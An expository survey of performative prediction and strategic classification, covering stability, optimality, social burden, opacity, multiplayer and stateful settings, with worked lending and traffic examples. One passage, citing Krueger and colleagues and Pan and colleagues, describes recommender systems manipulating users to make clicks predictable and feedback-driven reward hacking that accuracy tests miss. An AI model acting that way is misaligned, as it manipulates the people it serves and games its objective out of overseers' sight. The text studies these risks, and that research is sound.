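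Both approaches can miss the optimum if performative risk has several local minima. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives a method that searches the whole range of models while limiting regret, the total excess of the deployed models' performative risk over the optimum's. After deploying θ, the operator can score any other model φ on the resulting data. Deploying φ would shift those data by at most ε‖φ − θ‖, so its performative risk must lie within L_zε‖φ − θ‖ of that score. Suppose θ has a performative risk of 0.20, φ scores 0.40 on θ's data, L_z = 1, ε = 0.2 and the models are 0.5 apart. Then φ's performative risk is at least 0.30, which is higher than θ's, so the operator can discard φ without deploying it.

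According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's summary, regret after T deployments grows no faster than

√T + T^((k+1)/(k+2)) · (L_zε)^(k/(k+2))

up to constants and logarithms, where k measures the complexity of the problem and is at most the number of parameters. Without feedback only √T remains. With feedback and k = 10, halving the second term's contribution to average regret takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. The method also needs an upper limit on ε, which, as the previous section explained, past deployments alone can't supply.

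### From a sample to everyone else

Operators often observe how a small group reacts to a model before releasing it to many more people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model generalizes when the sample, the wider population or both react to it. One of its examples is a routing app that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers make the forecasts come true and the other drivers do the opposite, so the model performs very well in the test but poorly after release.

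For a model retrained on a reacting sample, they prove an upper limit on its excess risk in the original population, meaning how much worse it does there than the best available model. Part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample size n grows. The part due to reactions is proportional to

(m/n)^(1/q) · (r^(T−1) − 1)/(r − 1), with r = ε(1 + Lₐ)

Here m is the largest number of people in the sample whose data change in any round, T is the number of times the operator has fitted the model, and Lₐ limits how far the best fit moves when the data move. The exponent depends on q, which is at least 1 and specifies the version of the earth mover's distance. If a fixed share of the sample reacts, this part doesn't vanish as the sample grows, and if r is above 1, it grows exponentially with T.

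Rodemann and colleagues call the result a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A job centre that uses predictions to assign training wants to improve many people's prospects, but each person it helps makes its records a poorer guide to people it has not yet seen. Purely as an illustration, they use German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The records contain no actual predictions, but within 14 days 1,816 of the people (3%) had changed on at least one recorded feature. Treating those changes as reactions to a model gives a limit of about 0.30 on the gap between the model's error in the population and its error on the sample, and the reactions account for 0.29 of that. This limit is loose, because the errors are measured in logistic loss, and a forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69.

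They advise using the model from before any retraining, because it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later samples to estimate how many people will react. A retrained model could still do better in practice, because the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error, and the limit can grow with the number of reactions even if the error doesn't.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the model to the population as it is. Steering means changing the population so that the loss is lower. These correspond to the two terms of performative risk in the first section, the risk on current data and the change that deployment brings. Repeated retraining uses only learning, although it also changes the population as a by-product. The methods for finding the optimum use both learning and steering.

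How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. *Performative Power* (2022), by Hardt and colleagues, proposes a measure. Let U be a group of people, F the set of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm, z(u) person u's data as things stand, and z_f(u) the data if the firm made change f. Performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

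where the sum runs over everyone in U and "sup" means the largest value that any permitted change can approach. If the most disruptive change open to a navigation app would lengthen half its users' trips by 10 minutes and leave the rest alone, its performative power over trip times is 5 minutes. Sensitivity measures movement per unit of change in the parameters, whereas performative power measures the total movement within the firm's reach.

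Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model trained on current data exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times P, the firm's performative power. A firm with no performative power can therefore lower its risk only by learning from current data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, which is too small to affect the market price. In a simple model of competition, performative power is highest for a monopoly, increases if the firm can personalise its predictions, and drops to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. Researchers have since estimated performative power for online search.

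### Incentives that training can reveal

A system can start to change the data it later faces without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike raised this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), at about the time the first paper on performative prediction appeared. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Their example is a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system could raise its score by learning what users like, or by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. They call the second incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, and warn that a change in the learning algorithm or the training regime could reveal it, so that the learner starts to act on it. They propose controlling which incentives training reveals, since designers cannot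 list every manipulative strategy in advance.

A calculation in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding one round to the objective can be enough to change the best forecast. Suppose that an event usually happens 70% of the time, but that its frequency in the next round will be 0.3 times the current forecast plus 0.7 times the usual 70%. A forecaster who minimises squared error in the current round alone predicts 70%. If the next round also counts, at 0.9 of the weight, the best first forecast is about 76%. As with the coin, the exaggeration makes the first forecast less accurate but makes the next outcome easier to predict, by raising its frequency to about 72%.

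Later work raised the same concern about generative models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Pan and colleagues (2024), who showed that feedback can encourage reward hacking, where a system raises its score in unintended ways, and that accuracy tests can miss the resulting harm.

### Lower risk for whom?

Tsoy and colleagues also compare ordinary training with minimising performative risk when people react before the operator scores the forecast. The expected loss then splits into the squared error of the forecast and the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, and a worse forecast can win by reducing the uncertainty. Their formulas give these results for an event that happens 70% of the time without feedback:

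| Feedback | Method | Forecast | Resulting frequency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (0.3) | Ordinary training | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Positive (0.3) | Minimising performative risk | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| Negative (−0.3) | Ordinary training | 70% | 58% | 0.258 |
| Negative (−0.3) | Minimising performative risk | 58.8% | 61.4% | 0.238 |

With positive feedback, minimising performative risk lowers the loss by only 0.009, but it misstates the frequency by 10.5 percentage points and shifts it by 4.5 points. With negative feedback, ordinary training has larger side effects than minimising performative risk.

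One example of positive feedback is a drug with a placebo effect. If 70% of patients would normally benefit, the exaggerated forecast helps some of the other 30%. But if only 30% would normally benefit, the same formula gives an optimal forecast of 15%, and the share who benefit falls to 25.5%. The expected loss is again 0.201, because it depends on how predictable patients are, not on whether they are well or ill.

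The main objection to performative risk as a goal is that it measures the operator's loss, and lowering that loss may hurt the people the model is about. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example in which each outcome is random, and both its average and its spread are proportional to the prediction. If the outcomes were exam marks, the performatively optimal model would predict zero for every pupil, and every pupil would get zero. Lending has a milder version of the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a default also impoverishes the borrower, a harm that the usual loss function leaves out.

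Miller and colleagues reply that the operator can include such harms in the loss. A bank that wants few defaults as well as accurate forecasts can add a penalty that grows as the default rate moves away from a target. Under their conditions for location-scale families, performative risk stays convex with the penalty included, so the optimum can still be found. The penalty has no effect on repeated retraining, because each round fits the model to a fixed set of data, where the default rate, and therefore the penalty, is the same for every model.

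Stable models can also harm people. In the exam example, every model is stable because the average mark always matches the prediction. If a model caused low marks by predicting them, it would pass every check against the data, and retraining would produce the same model each time.

The objection therefore applies to a loss that measures only accuracy, and it gives no reason to prefer retraining. But this reply works only if the operator includes the harm in the loss and records the data needed to measure it. If a robotaxi's driving policy led pedestrians to stay well back from the kerb, their movements would be easier to predict. If the loss counted only prediction errors and collisions, that policy could have a lower performative risk than a more considerate one, no matter how much longer people had to wait to cross.

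## Strategic classification: deriving the reaction from people's incentives

The results so far take the distribution map as given. They assume a limit on how far people's reactions can move the data, but they don't predict what people will do. Strategic classification predicts this for one common case, in which people know a classifier's rule and spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. An analyst who knows how much people value a good decision, and how much money or effort each change would take, can work out D(θ) before anyone deploys the model.

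*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school choosing applicants. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so the number of books at home helps predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads. This illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Kehrenberg and colleagues caution that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law, since a traffic forecast can lead drivers to fill a road without any of them trying to manipulate the forecast.

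### The game

The firm moves first and publishes a classifier f, with f(x) = 1 for people it accepts and 0 for people it rejects. A person with features x then picks new features x′ to maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′, on a scale that sets the value of acceptance at 1. The x′ that maximizes this expression is the person's best response. People who already pass do nothing. People who fail switch to the cheapest features that pass if the cost is below 1, and otherwise stay as they are.

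The firm sees only the changed features, but its decision is judged against the truth about the original ones. Unread books do not make anyone a better student, so accepting an applicant because of them is a mistake.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best choice, given how the follower will respond. Perdomo and colleagues point out that in strategic classification this choice is the performatively optimal model. D(θ) is the distribution that results from taking each person in the original population, with features x and outcome y, and replacing x with their best response to θ while leaving y unchanged. The loss the leader wants to minimize is then the performative risk.

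### A lender that raises the bar

Suppose that applicants with a true credit score of 600 or more repay their loans and the rest default. Each applicant is willing to inflate their score by up to 50 points, for example by opening extra credit cards, which doesn't affect whether they repay. There are 1,000 applicants, five at each whole-number true score from 500 to 699.

If the lender publishes a bar of 600, the 250 applicants between 550 and 599 buy enough points to pass, and then default. The lender can prevent this by raising the bar to 650. An applicant at 599 would then need 51 points, more than she will pay for. But applicants between 600 and 649, who would have repaid, must now buy up to 50 points to get a loan.

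| Bar | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants rejected | Average points that a qualified applicant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 125 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | 12.75 |
| 675 | 0 | 125 | 28.5 |

With a bar of 650, the lender gets every decision right, so 650 is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Repeated retraining that starts at 600 does not reach it. This assumes that the lender eventually learns who would have repaid, including among the people it rejected. With the bar at 600, nearly everyone with a score of exactly 600 defaults, so the best fit to the data is a bar of 601. Applicants then bunch at 601, the lender moves to 602, and so on. The bar stops rising at 625, where just over half of the people bunched at it are qualified and raising it further would reject more good applicants than bad ones. The stable model makes 125 mistakes that the optimal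 model avoids, but honest applicants have to do much less to be approved.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a single bar is also enough when there are many features, provided that the costs are separable:

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

A separable cost depends on one number for where a person starts and another, c₂, for where she ends up, as when parents pay only for the extra books. Everyone who needs to change then aims for the cheapest features that pass, so the firm loses nothing by accepting everyone whose c₂ is above a threshold. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

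The firm must also know people's costs, as the lender did when it chose 650. In tests on review spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that their method beat a standard classifier even when the cost function was only roughly correct and there was only a little gaming. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) considers a firm that knows neither people's costs nor their true features, and has to learn a good rule from how people respond, one after another.

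### Who pays for the accuracy

The last column of the table measures what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call social burden. It is the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to pass:

Burden(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1]

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" assumes that moving to features with a higher chance of a good outcome costs something, and moving to features with a lower chance costs nothing. Then any rule that is more accurate than the best rule for people who don't react also has a higher social burden. In the lender example, the real choice is between 600 and 650, because a bar above 650 is worse for both the lender and qualified applicants.

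The right bar within that range depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. After a natural disaster, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their features, but giving aid to people who don't need it is also a serious loss. In such cases, Milli and colleagues suggest a bar between the two extremes. They also suggest starting low and raising the bar gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, swapped advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

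The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same true scores but pays twice as much for each point. With the bar at 650, its social burden is twice as high. Its members will pay for only 25 points, so the lender rejects those with true scores between 600 and 624, all of whom would have repaid. Raising the bar widens the gap between the two groups' burdens, and Milli and colleagues prove that the same happens when costs are equal but qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores.

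They found this pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. In their calculations, a higher cutoff increased the difference in burden between these groups, however hard they assumed it was to raise a score by a point. The size of the difference depends on how hard that is, which the credit data do not measure.

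### Gaming and real improvement

The lender's problem would be different if applicants gained points by paying off debts, so that each point gained made them a better risk. Suppose people still repay if they score at least 600. With the bar at 600, the 250 applicants between 550 and 599 improve enough to qualify, and 750 people get loans and repay them. With the bar at 650, nobody below 600 tries to qualify, and only 500 people get loans.

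Both bars have an error rate of zero, because everyone the lender accepts repays and everyone it rejects would have defaulted. A lender that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to choose the lower bar, even though it leaves 250 more people able to repay a loan.

The lender can't tell gaming from improvement by looking at scores, because applicants bunch at 600 in both cases. It has to see whether they repay. If they do, retraining leaves the bar at 600, but if they default, retraining starts raising it toward 625.

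In Hardt and colleagues' game, any change people make to their features is gaming, because y depends only on the original features. The distribution map has no such restriction, so it can also represent improvement, where y changes along with x. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), cited in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), studied a version in which people can invest effort to change the true outcome. Which version applies depends on the feature, and a single model may use both kinds of feature.

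### A score instead of a bar

The response is simpler when people want a better score and there is no bar to clear. Perdomo and colleagues use this version in their credit-scoring simulation. Suppose that an applicant's predicted risk of default rises with θx, where x is a feature such as the number of open credit lines. The applicant wants θx′ to be low but pays a cost that grows with the square of the change, so she maximizes

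−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

Here ε is large when changes are cheap. The slope of this expression with respect to x′ is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε. Setting it to zero gives the best response:

x′ = x − εθ

If θ = 0.4 and ε = 5, every applicant closes two credit lines. Doubling the model's weight on credit lines would make everyone close four. With several features, the same formula applies to each one that people can change, while features such as age stay fixed.

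The cost parameter ε is also the sensitivity in the retraining theorem. Two models θ and θ′ shift the whole population by εθ and εθ′, so the resulting distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. Retraining therefore settles if changes are costly enough and the loss meets the theorem's conditions. Perdomo and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for strategic classification. The guarantee doesn't cover the lender with a bar, whose loss counts wrong decisions and is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

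The formula is simple because it relies on the strong assumption that each reduction in predicted risk is worth the same to everyone. Everyone therefore moves by the same amount, including people whose scores are already excellent. With a hard cutoff, only people within reach of it would move.

### Guessing at a hidden rule

Firms often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but people can still learn about a rule from the decisions it produces. Ghalme and colleagues consider a firm that designs its classifier for people who know it, and then hides it. People estimate the rule from a sample of past decisions and respond to their estimate. The price of opacity is the resulting increase in the firm's error rate:

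price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the firm's rule, f̂ is what people believe it to be, and err(f, f̂) is the error rate when the firm uses f and people respond to f̂.

A small mistake in f̂ can have a large effect. Suppose the lender hides its bar of 650 and applicants believe it is 640. Those between 600 and 639 raise their scores to 640, and the lender rejects them. Those between 640 and 649 think they already pass, so they do nothing and are rejected too. Only 50 of the 1,000 original scores fall between the two bars, but the lender now rejects 250 people who would have repaid.

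Overestimating the bar does less damage. If applicants believe it is 660, those with scores of 610 or higher buy more points than they need and pass, while the 50 applicants between 600 and 609 think the bar is out of reach and don't try.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes the enlargement set. With the bar known, all of them would have passed, and with the bar hidden, all of them fail. For some, this corrects a mistake, because the firm should never have accepted them. But the firm can't correct more mistakes than it was making, so if E is the share of people in the set,

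price of opacity ≥ E − 2 err(f, f)

Secrecy therefore makes the firm less accurate whenever the enlargement set is more than twice its error rate with a known rule.

In simulations with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform, the price of opacity was about nine percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions and still about four points when each saw 4,096. Applicants with few connections did worst, since they had fewer decisions to learn from. One simulated applicant would have passed with her true features, but most of the people she knew had been rejected, so she changed her features and failed.

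This is evidence against hiding a rule that the firm designed to be public, but it does not settle whether a firm can benefit from hiding a rule it designed to be secret. A lender that kept its bar at 600 and hid it might still do well if applicants had no idea where it was. Ghalme and colleagues also show that a firm can again learn a good rule if it can predict people's estimates of the rule, but it must then know what people believe as well as how hard it is for them to change their features.

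### Why exact best response is a fragile assumption

If everyone responded exactly, the lender's data would show a cluster of applicants at the bar and nobody just below it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) looked for this pattern and mostly didn't find it. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 appears smooth, even though lenders then commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

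They did find jumps in the scores of New York school exams, where teachers nudged pupils over the pass mark during grading. The teachers knew the rule and had full control over the score. The jumps disappeared after a reform of grading.

The credit data are weaker evidence than the exams, because lenders also consider other features and may use different cut-offs. But a field experiment in Kenya found the same imprecision among people who could see the rule. Letting costs vary from person to person doesn't explain the imprecision, since everyone who moves in the model still moves exactly to the cut-off.

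Assuming that everyone best-responds exactly also makes conclusions about retraining fragile, because they can change if a few people don't react. In the lender example, the bar stopped at 625 because nobody was left between 575 and 624, so lowering it would not have improved the fit to the data. Suppose instead that one applicant in ten never reacts. Some of these people have scores between 600 and 624 and would repay, but the lender is rejecting them. When the bar reaches 624, the best fit to the data is a bar of 600, so the lender lowers the bar and it starts rising again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in a one-feature model like this, no stable bar exists if any share of randomly chosen people, however small, does not react.

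Their alternative is noisy response, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. One applicant acts as if the bar were 643 and another as if it were 658, with errors that average zero and have standard deviation σ. The noise smooths out the pile and the gap. When the rule is a bar, the share of the population that differs between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most |θ − θ′|/(2σ). If σ is 10 points, raising the bar by one point changes at most 5% of the distribution. Noise also restores a stable point, even when some people never react. The point is stable at least locally, meaning that small adjustments to the bar bring no first-order gain.

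The bar a firm should set depends on how it models people's reactions. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider populations in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth to them, and a lower bar never gets anyone a worse decision. Under mild conditions, exact best response leads to the highest optimal bar of all such populations, and therefore the highest social burden. In their simulations, the optimal bar and the social burden both fell as σ rose.

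This seems to conflict with the finding that rough knowledge of a hidden rule hurts qualified people. But Jagadeesan and colleagues let the firm account for the noise when it chooses its bar, while Ghalme and colleagues keep the bar where it would be if everyone knew it. Social burden also counts only the least effort needed to pass. It leaves out the effort people waste on changes that are too large or too small, which are both common when responses are noisy.

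### Who leads and who follows

The lender led because applicants could respond to its bar before it changed the bar again. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order reverses if the firm updates much faster than people do. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. Beating the current filter is pointless, so they do better to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adjusted to them.

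Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

One might expect a firm to lose by letting people lead, but in some standard problems both sides gain. Suppose that a firm predicts an outcome y from a single feature x. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and before anyone reacts y = x exactly. People want high predictions and can raise x by any amount μ up to 2, without changing y. The firm predicts θx and minimizes half the squared error. If people shift by μ, the firm's best reply is

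θ = 1/(1 + μ²)

and people gain θμ.

| Who leads | Shift μ | Firm's θ | People's gain | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the firm leads, people take the rule as fixed and shift as far as they can, so the firm gives the feature little weight. When people lead, they know that a larger shift will make the firm reduce that weight. They stop at μ = 1, where θμ is highest, and the firm can rely more on the feature because it is less manipulated. If people could shift by at most 1, the result would be the same whoever led. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, too, both sides do at least as well when people lead as when the firm does, provided that only people with y = 0 manipulate their features.

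The benefit depends on treating everyone as a single player. One person's shift has almost no effect on the firm's model, so each person would still gain by going all the way to 2. If everyone did so, the advantage would disappear. Drivers who log off together have to coordinate to solve this problem, which would be much harder for loan applicants who have never met, however often the lender retrains.

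## Slow reactions, memory and several learners

The basic theory does not represent who reacts faster, because its distribution map leaves out time. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, people in it react to every model as if it were the first. A round of retraining could last an hour or two years, as long as people have time to finish reacting.

In practice, an applicant who closed two credit cards to score better under last year's model starts this year with fewer cards, and may not hear about this year's model for months.

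### Adding memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. It gives the new data distribution from the previous one and the deployed model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

This is the stateful setting, and the basic theory is the special case in which the previous data make no difference. If the operator leaves one model in place, the data can now go on changing for many rounds. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that

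W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

so that ε limits the influence of the previous data as well as that of the model. If ε is below 1, keeping the same model brings any two starting populations closer together each round, and the data approach a limiting distribution that depends only on θ. If ε is 1 or more, the data may alternate between two distributions forever, even though nobody touches the model.

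A model that fits the current data may stop fitting if those data are still moving. Brown and colleagues therefore look for a stable pair, a distribution d and a model θ such that d is the limiting distribution of θ, and θ is the best fit to d. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

where β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss, as in the basic theorem. To see why, compare two operators whose data are p apart and whose models are q apart. After one round, their data are at most ε(p + q) apart. The best fit moves by at most β/γ per unit of movement in the data, so the retrained models are at most (β/γ)ε(p + q) apart. The two distances add up to ε(1 + β/γ)(p + q), which is smaller than p + q if the condition holds.

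This condition is stricter than the basic one, ε < γ/β, because memory can amplify a reaction. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the forecast. With ε = 0.6, raising the forecast by 1 and keeping it there raises the next outcome by 0.6, the one after by 0.96, and later outcomes by amounts that approach 1.5. In general, the limiting distributions of two models can be up to ε/(1 − ε) times as far apart as the models. Replacing ε with this ratio in the basic condition gives the new one. With squared loss, β = γ and the limit on ε falls from 1 to ½. At ε = 0.6, retraining every round multiplies the gap between successive forecasts by 1.2, so the forecasts never settle.

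### Slow reactions in one number

Memory can also mean that people take several rounds to complete a reaction that the basic map treats as immediate. The following illustration uses made-up numbers. The data have mean m, which moves a fraction λ of the way towards a + εθ in each round. The learner sets θ to the last mean it observed, so

mₜ = (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁ + λ(a + εmₜ₋₁)

Here ε is negative when people react against the forecast. The stable value is a/(1 − ε), and each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − λ(1 − ε).

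| Feedback ε | Speed λ | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | Overshoots further each round |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Settles quickly |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Error halves every round |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Error halves in about 14 rounds |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.02 | Runs away slowly |

Suppose a = 100 and ε = −1.5, which makes the stable value 40. Starting from 44, if people react immediately, the mean moves to 34, 49 and then 26.5. If they move only halfway to their full reaction each round, it moves to 39, 40.25 and then 39.94. Reacting slowly dampens the overshoot, much as averaging old and new data did for the overreacting drivers.

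Waiting longer between retrainings removes this benefit. With λ = 0.5, an operator that retrains every third round gives people time to complete 87.5% of their reaction. Each retraining then multiplies the error by about −1.19, so the models diverge. An operator that retrains every round would reach the stable value.

When feedback is positive, slow reactions delay the outcome without changing it, and an operator can easily think the model has settled while it is still moving. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a model that moves by one unit in a retraining still has another 19 units to move. Small differences between successive models are therefore poor evidence that people have finished adapting, unless the operator also knows how fast people adapt.

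Brown and colleagues describe the same gradual response for whole distributions, but their general theorem covers only some cases. The previous data have weight 1 − λ, so the theorem's ε must be at least that large. Since β is never smaller than γ, the condition can hold only if λ is above ½. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for people who complete less than half of their adjustment between retrainings, although the table shows such a population settling when ε is 0.5.

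They also analyse a different kind of delay, in which the population consists of k equal groups that hear about models at different speeds. One group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. The basic condition ε < γ/β is enough here. The operator can retrain every round or wait k rounds until every group has caught up. In a credit-scoring simulation with three groups and weak or moderate reactions, waiting needed fewer retrainings, but retraining every round reached the stable model sooner. With moderate reactions, the best-informed group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group over the first ten rounds, under either schedule.

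Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They advise reading their guarantees as statements about what happens if the world's response is mild enough.

Other papers model different ways the data can depend on the past. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2022) assumes that each new case depends on the previous case and the current model. The expected squared distance to the stable model still falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a population whose mix of groups changes with the model's accuracy on each group. *How to Learn When Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo and colleagues, 2022) seeks the model with the lowest performative risk, rather than a stable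 model, when the data react gradually.

### A moving target

In all these versions, the data have no outside causes of change. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add a share αₜ of data that the model doesn't affect:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

The outside distribution Pₜ can change from round to round, as it would in a recession. The stable model then changes too, and retraining can only follow it. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most c = (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ, after which the stable model moves again. If it moves by Δ every round and c stays the same, the deployed model ends up at most Δ/(1 − c) behind. This bound is 2Δ when c is 0.5 and 20Δ when c is 0.95.

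Outside data can therefore help or hurt. If they always make up at least half of the total, the limit on ε doubles, because the model influences a smaller share of the data it learns from. But if Pₜ changes erratically, the stable model moves a long way between rounds, and the last round's data poorly predict the next round's. The analysis assumes people react to each model immediately, so it does not cover a population that is still adjusting to the previous model while outside conditions change.

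### Several learners, one population

The data a firm collects may also depend on its competitors. Drivers choose a route after looking at several navigation apps, and students tailor their applications to more than one university. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives each firm i its own loss and distribution map, Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), which depends on every firm's model.

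The models form a performatively stable equilibrium if no firm could do better by refitting to the data that the current set of models produces. In the usual case, where a firm's loss depends only on its own model and data, each firm simply retrains separately. Narang and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique equilibrium if

√(Σ(εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1

where εᵢ limits how far firm i's data move per unit of change in all the firms' parameters taken together. With one firm, this is the basic condition.

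Retraining can fail for a group of firms even if it would work for any one of them while the others stood still. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that two apps forecast the same trip and each extra minute in either forecast puts off enough drivers to shorten the trip by 0.6 minutes:

trip time = 66 − 0.6(θ₁ + θ₂)

The stable forecast is 30 minutes for both apps. If one app stays at 30 while the other starts at 35 and retrains, the second app's forecast moves to 27, 31.8 and 28.9, and eventually settles at 30. If both start at 35 and retrain, their forecasts move to 24, 37.2 and 21.4, and the swings keep growing. Each app responds to an error that both of them caused, so together they overcorrect. More firms do not always mean more feedback. If the two apps had split one app's users between them, each would have half the influence and the total feedback would be unchanged.

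A performatively stable equilibrium generally differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which no firm could lower its loss by changing its model while the others kept theirs. As with a single firm's stable and optimal models, the two differ because retraining ignores how a firm's own model changes the data. Narang and colleagues can find Nash equilibria efficiently only under more restrictive conditions, and they leave open which kind of equilibrium is better for everyone taken together.

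They also assume that every firm knows the others' parameters, arguing that people could not react to models that were not public. This assumption suits published admission rules better than proprietary software, since people can react to a car's behaviour without knowing its code. Firms that only retrain on their own data don't need this knowledge, but the theorem applies only if they all retrain at the same time.

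### Stability through randomization

The convergence theorems so far all assume a limit on how strongly people react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes that limit by considering the stability of a mixture of models instead of a single model. The operator keeps several models and picks one at random for each case. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

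Any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero produces such a mixture. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same recorded cases. Each case comes from the model in use at the time, so that model's loss on the case is an unbiased estimate of its loss on the data it gives rise to. Low average regret therefore makes an equal mixture of all the past models nearly stable, in expectation, however people react.

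For the road that fills whenever an app predicts light traffic, retraining on the latest outcome made the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes instead gives forecasts of 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approach the performatively optimal value of ½. In the long run, half of the forecasts are exactly ½ and are followed by an empty road, while the rest are slightly below ½ and are followed by a full one. No fixed forecast would have done much better on this record. For squared error on outcomes between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound limits the advantage of any such forecast to at most (ln T + 1)/T after T rounds, or about 0.056 after 100.

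Farina and Perdomo cite a result by Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) that explains why randomizing is useful. When εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. They also extend their method to several learners and to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) has a similar goal for several learners.

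This kind of stability is a weaker guarantee than the original kind. The individual models may keep changing, and the mixture can still be far from optimal on other problems. The operator must also keep old models in use, and people must react to whichever model the operator picks for them. If they react to the mixture as a whole, the theorem for a single learner no longer applies as stated.

### When the model acts

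A credit model makes one prediction per applicant, but a system that drives a car makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning is the usual framework for training such systems. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the learner chooses an action a, and it receives a reward r(s, a). Transition probabilities P determine the next state. The learner looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward, where each step's reward counts ω times as much as the previous step's. (The papers write γ for this discount factor.)

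Ordinary reinforcement learning treats P and r as fixed. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both depend on the deployed policy, and one of their motivating examples is an automated vehicle that changes how pedestrians and other cars behave. Let V(π′; π) be the value of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. A policy π is performatively stable if it has the highest value in its own environment:

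V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′

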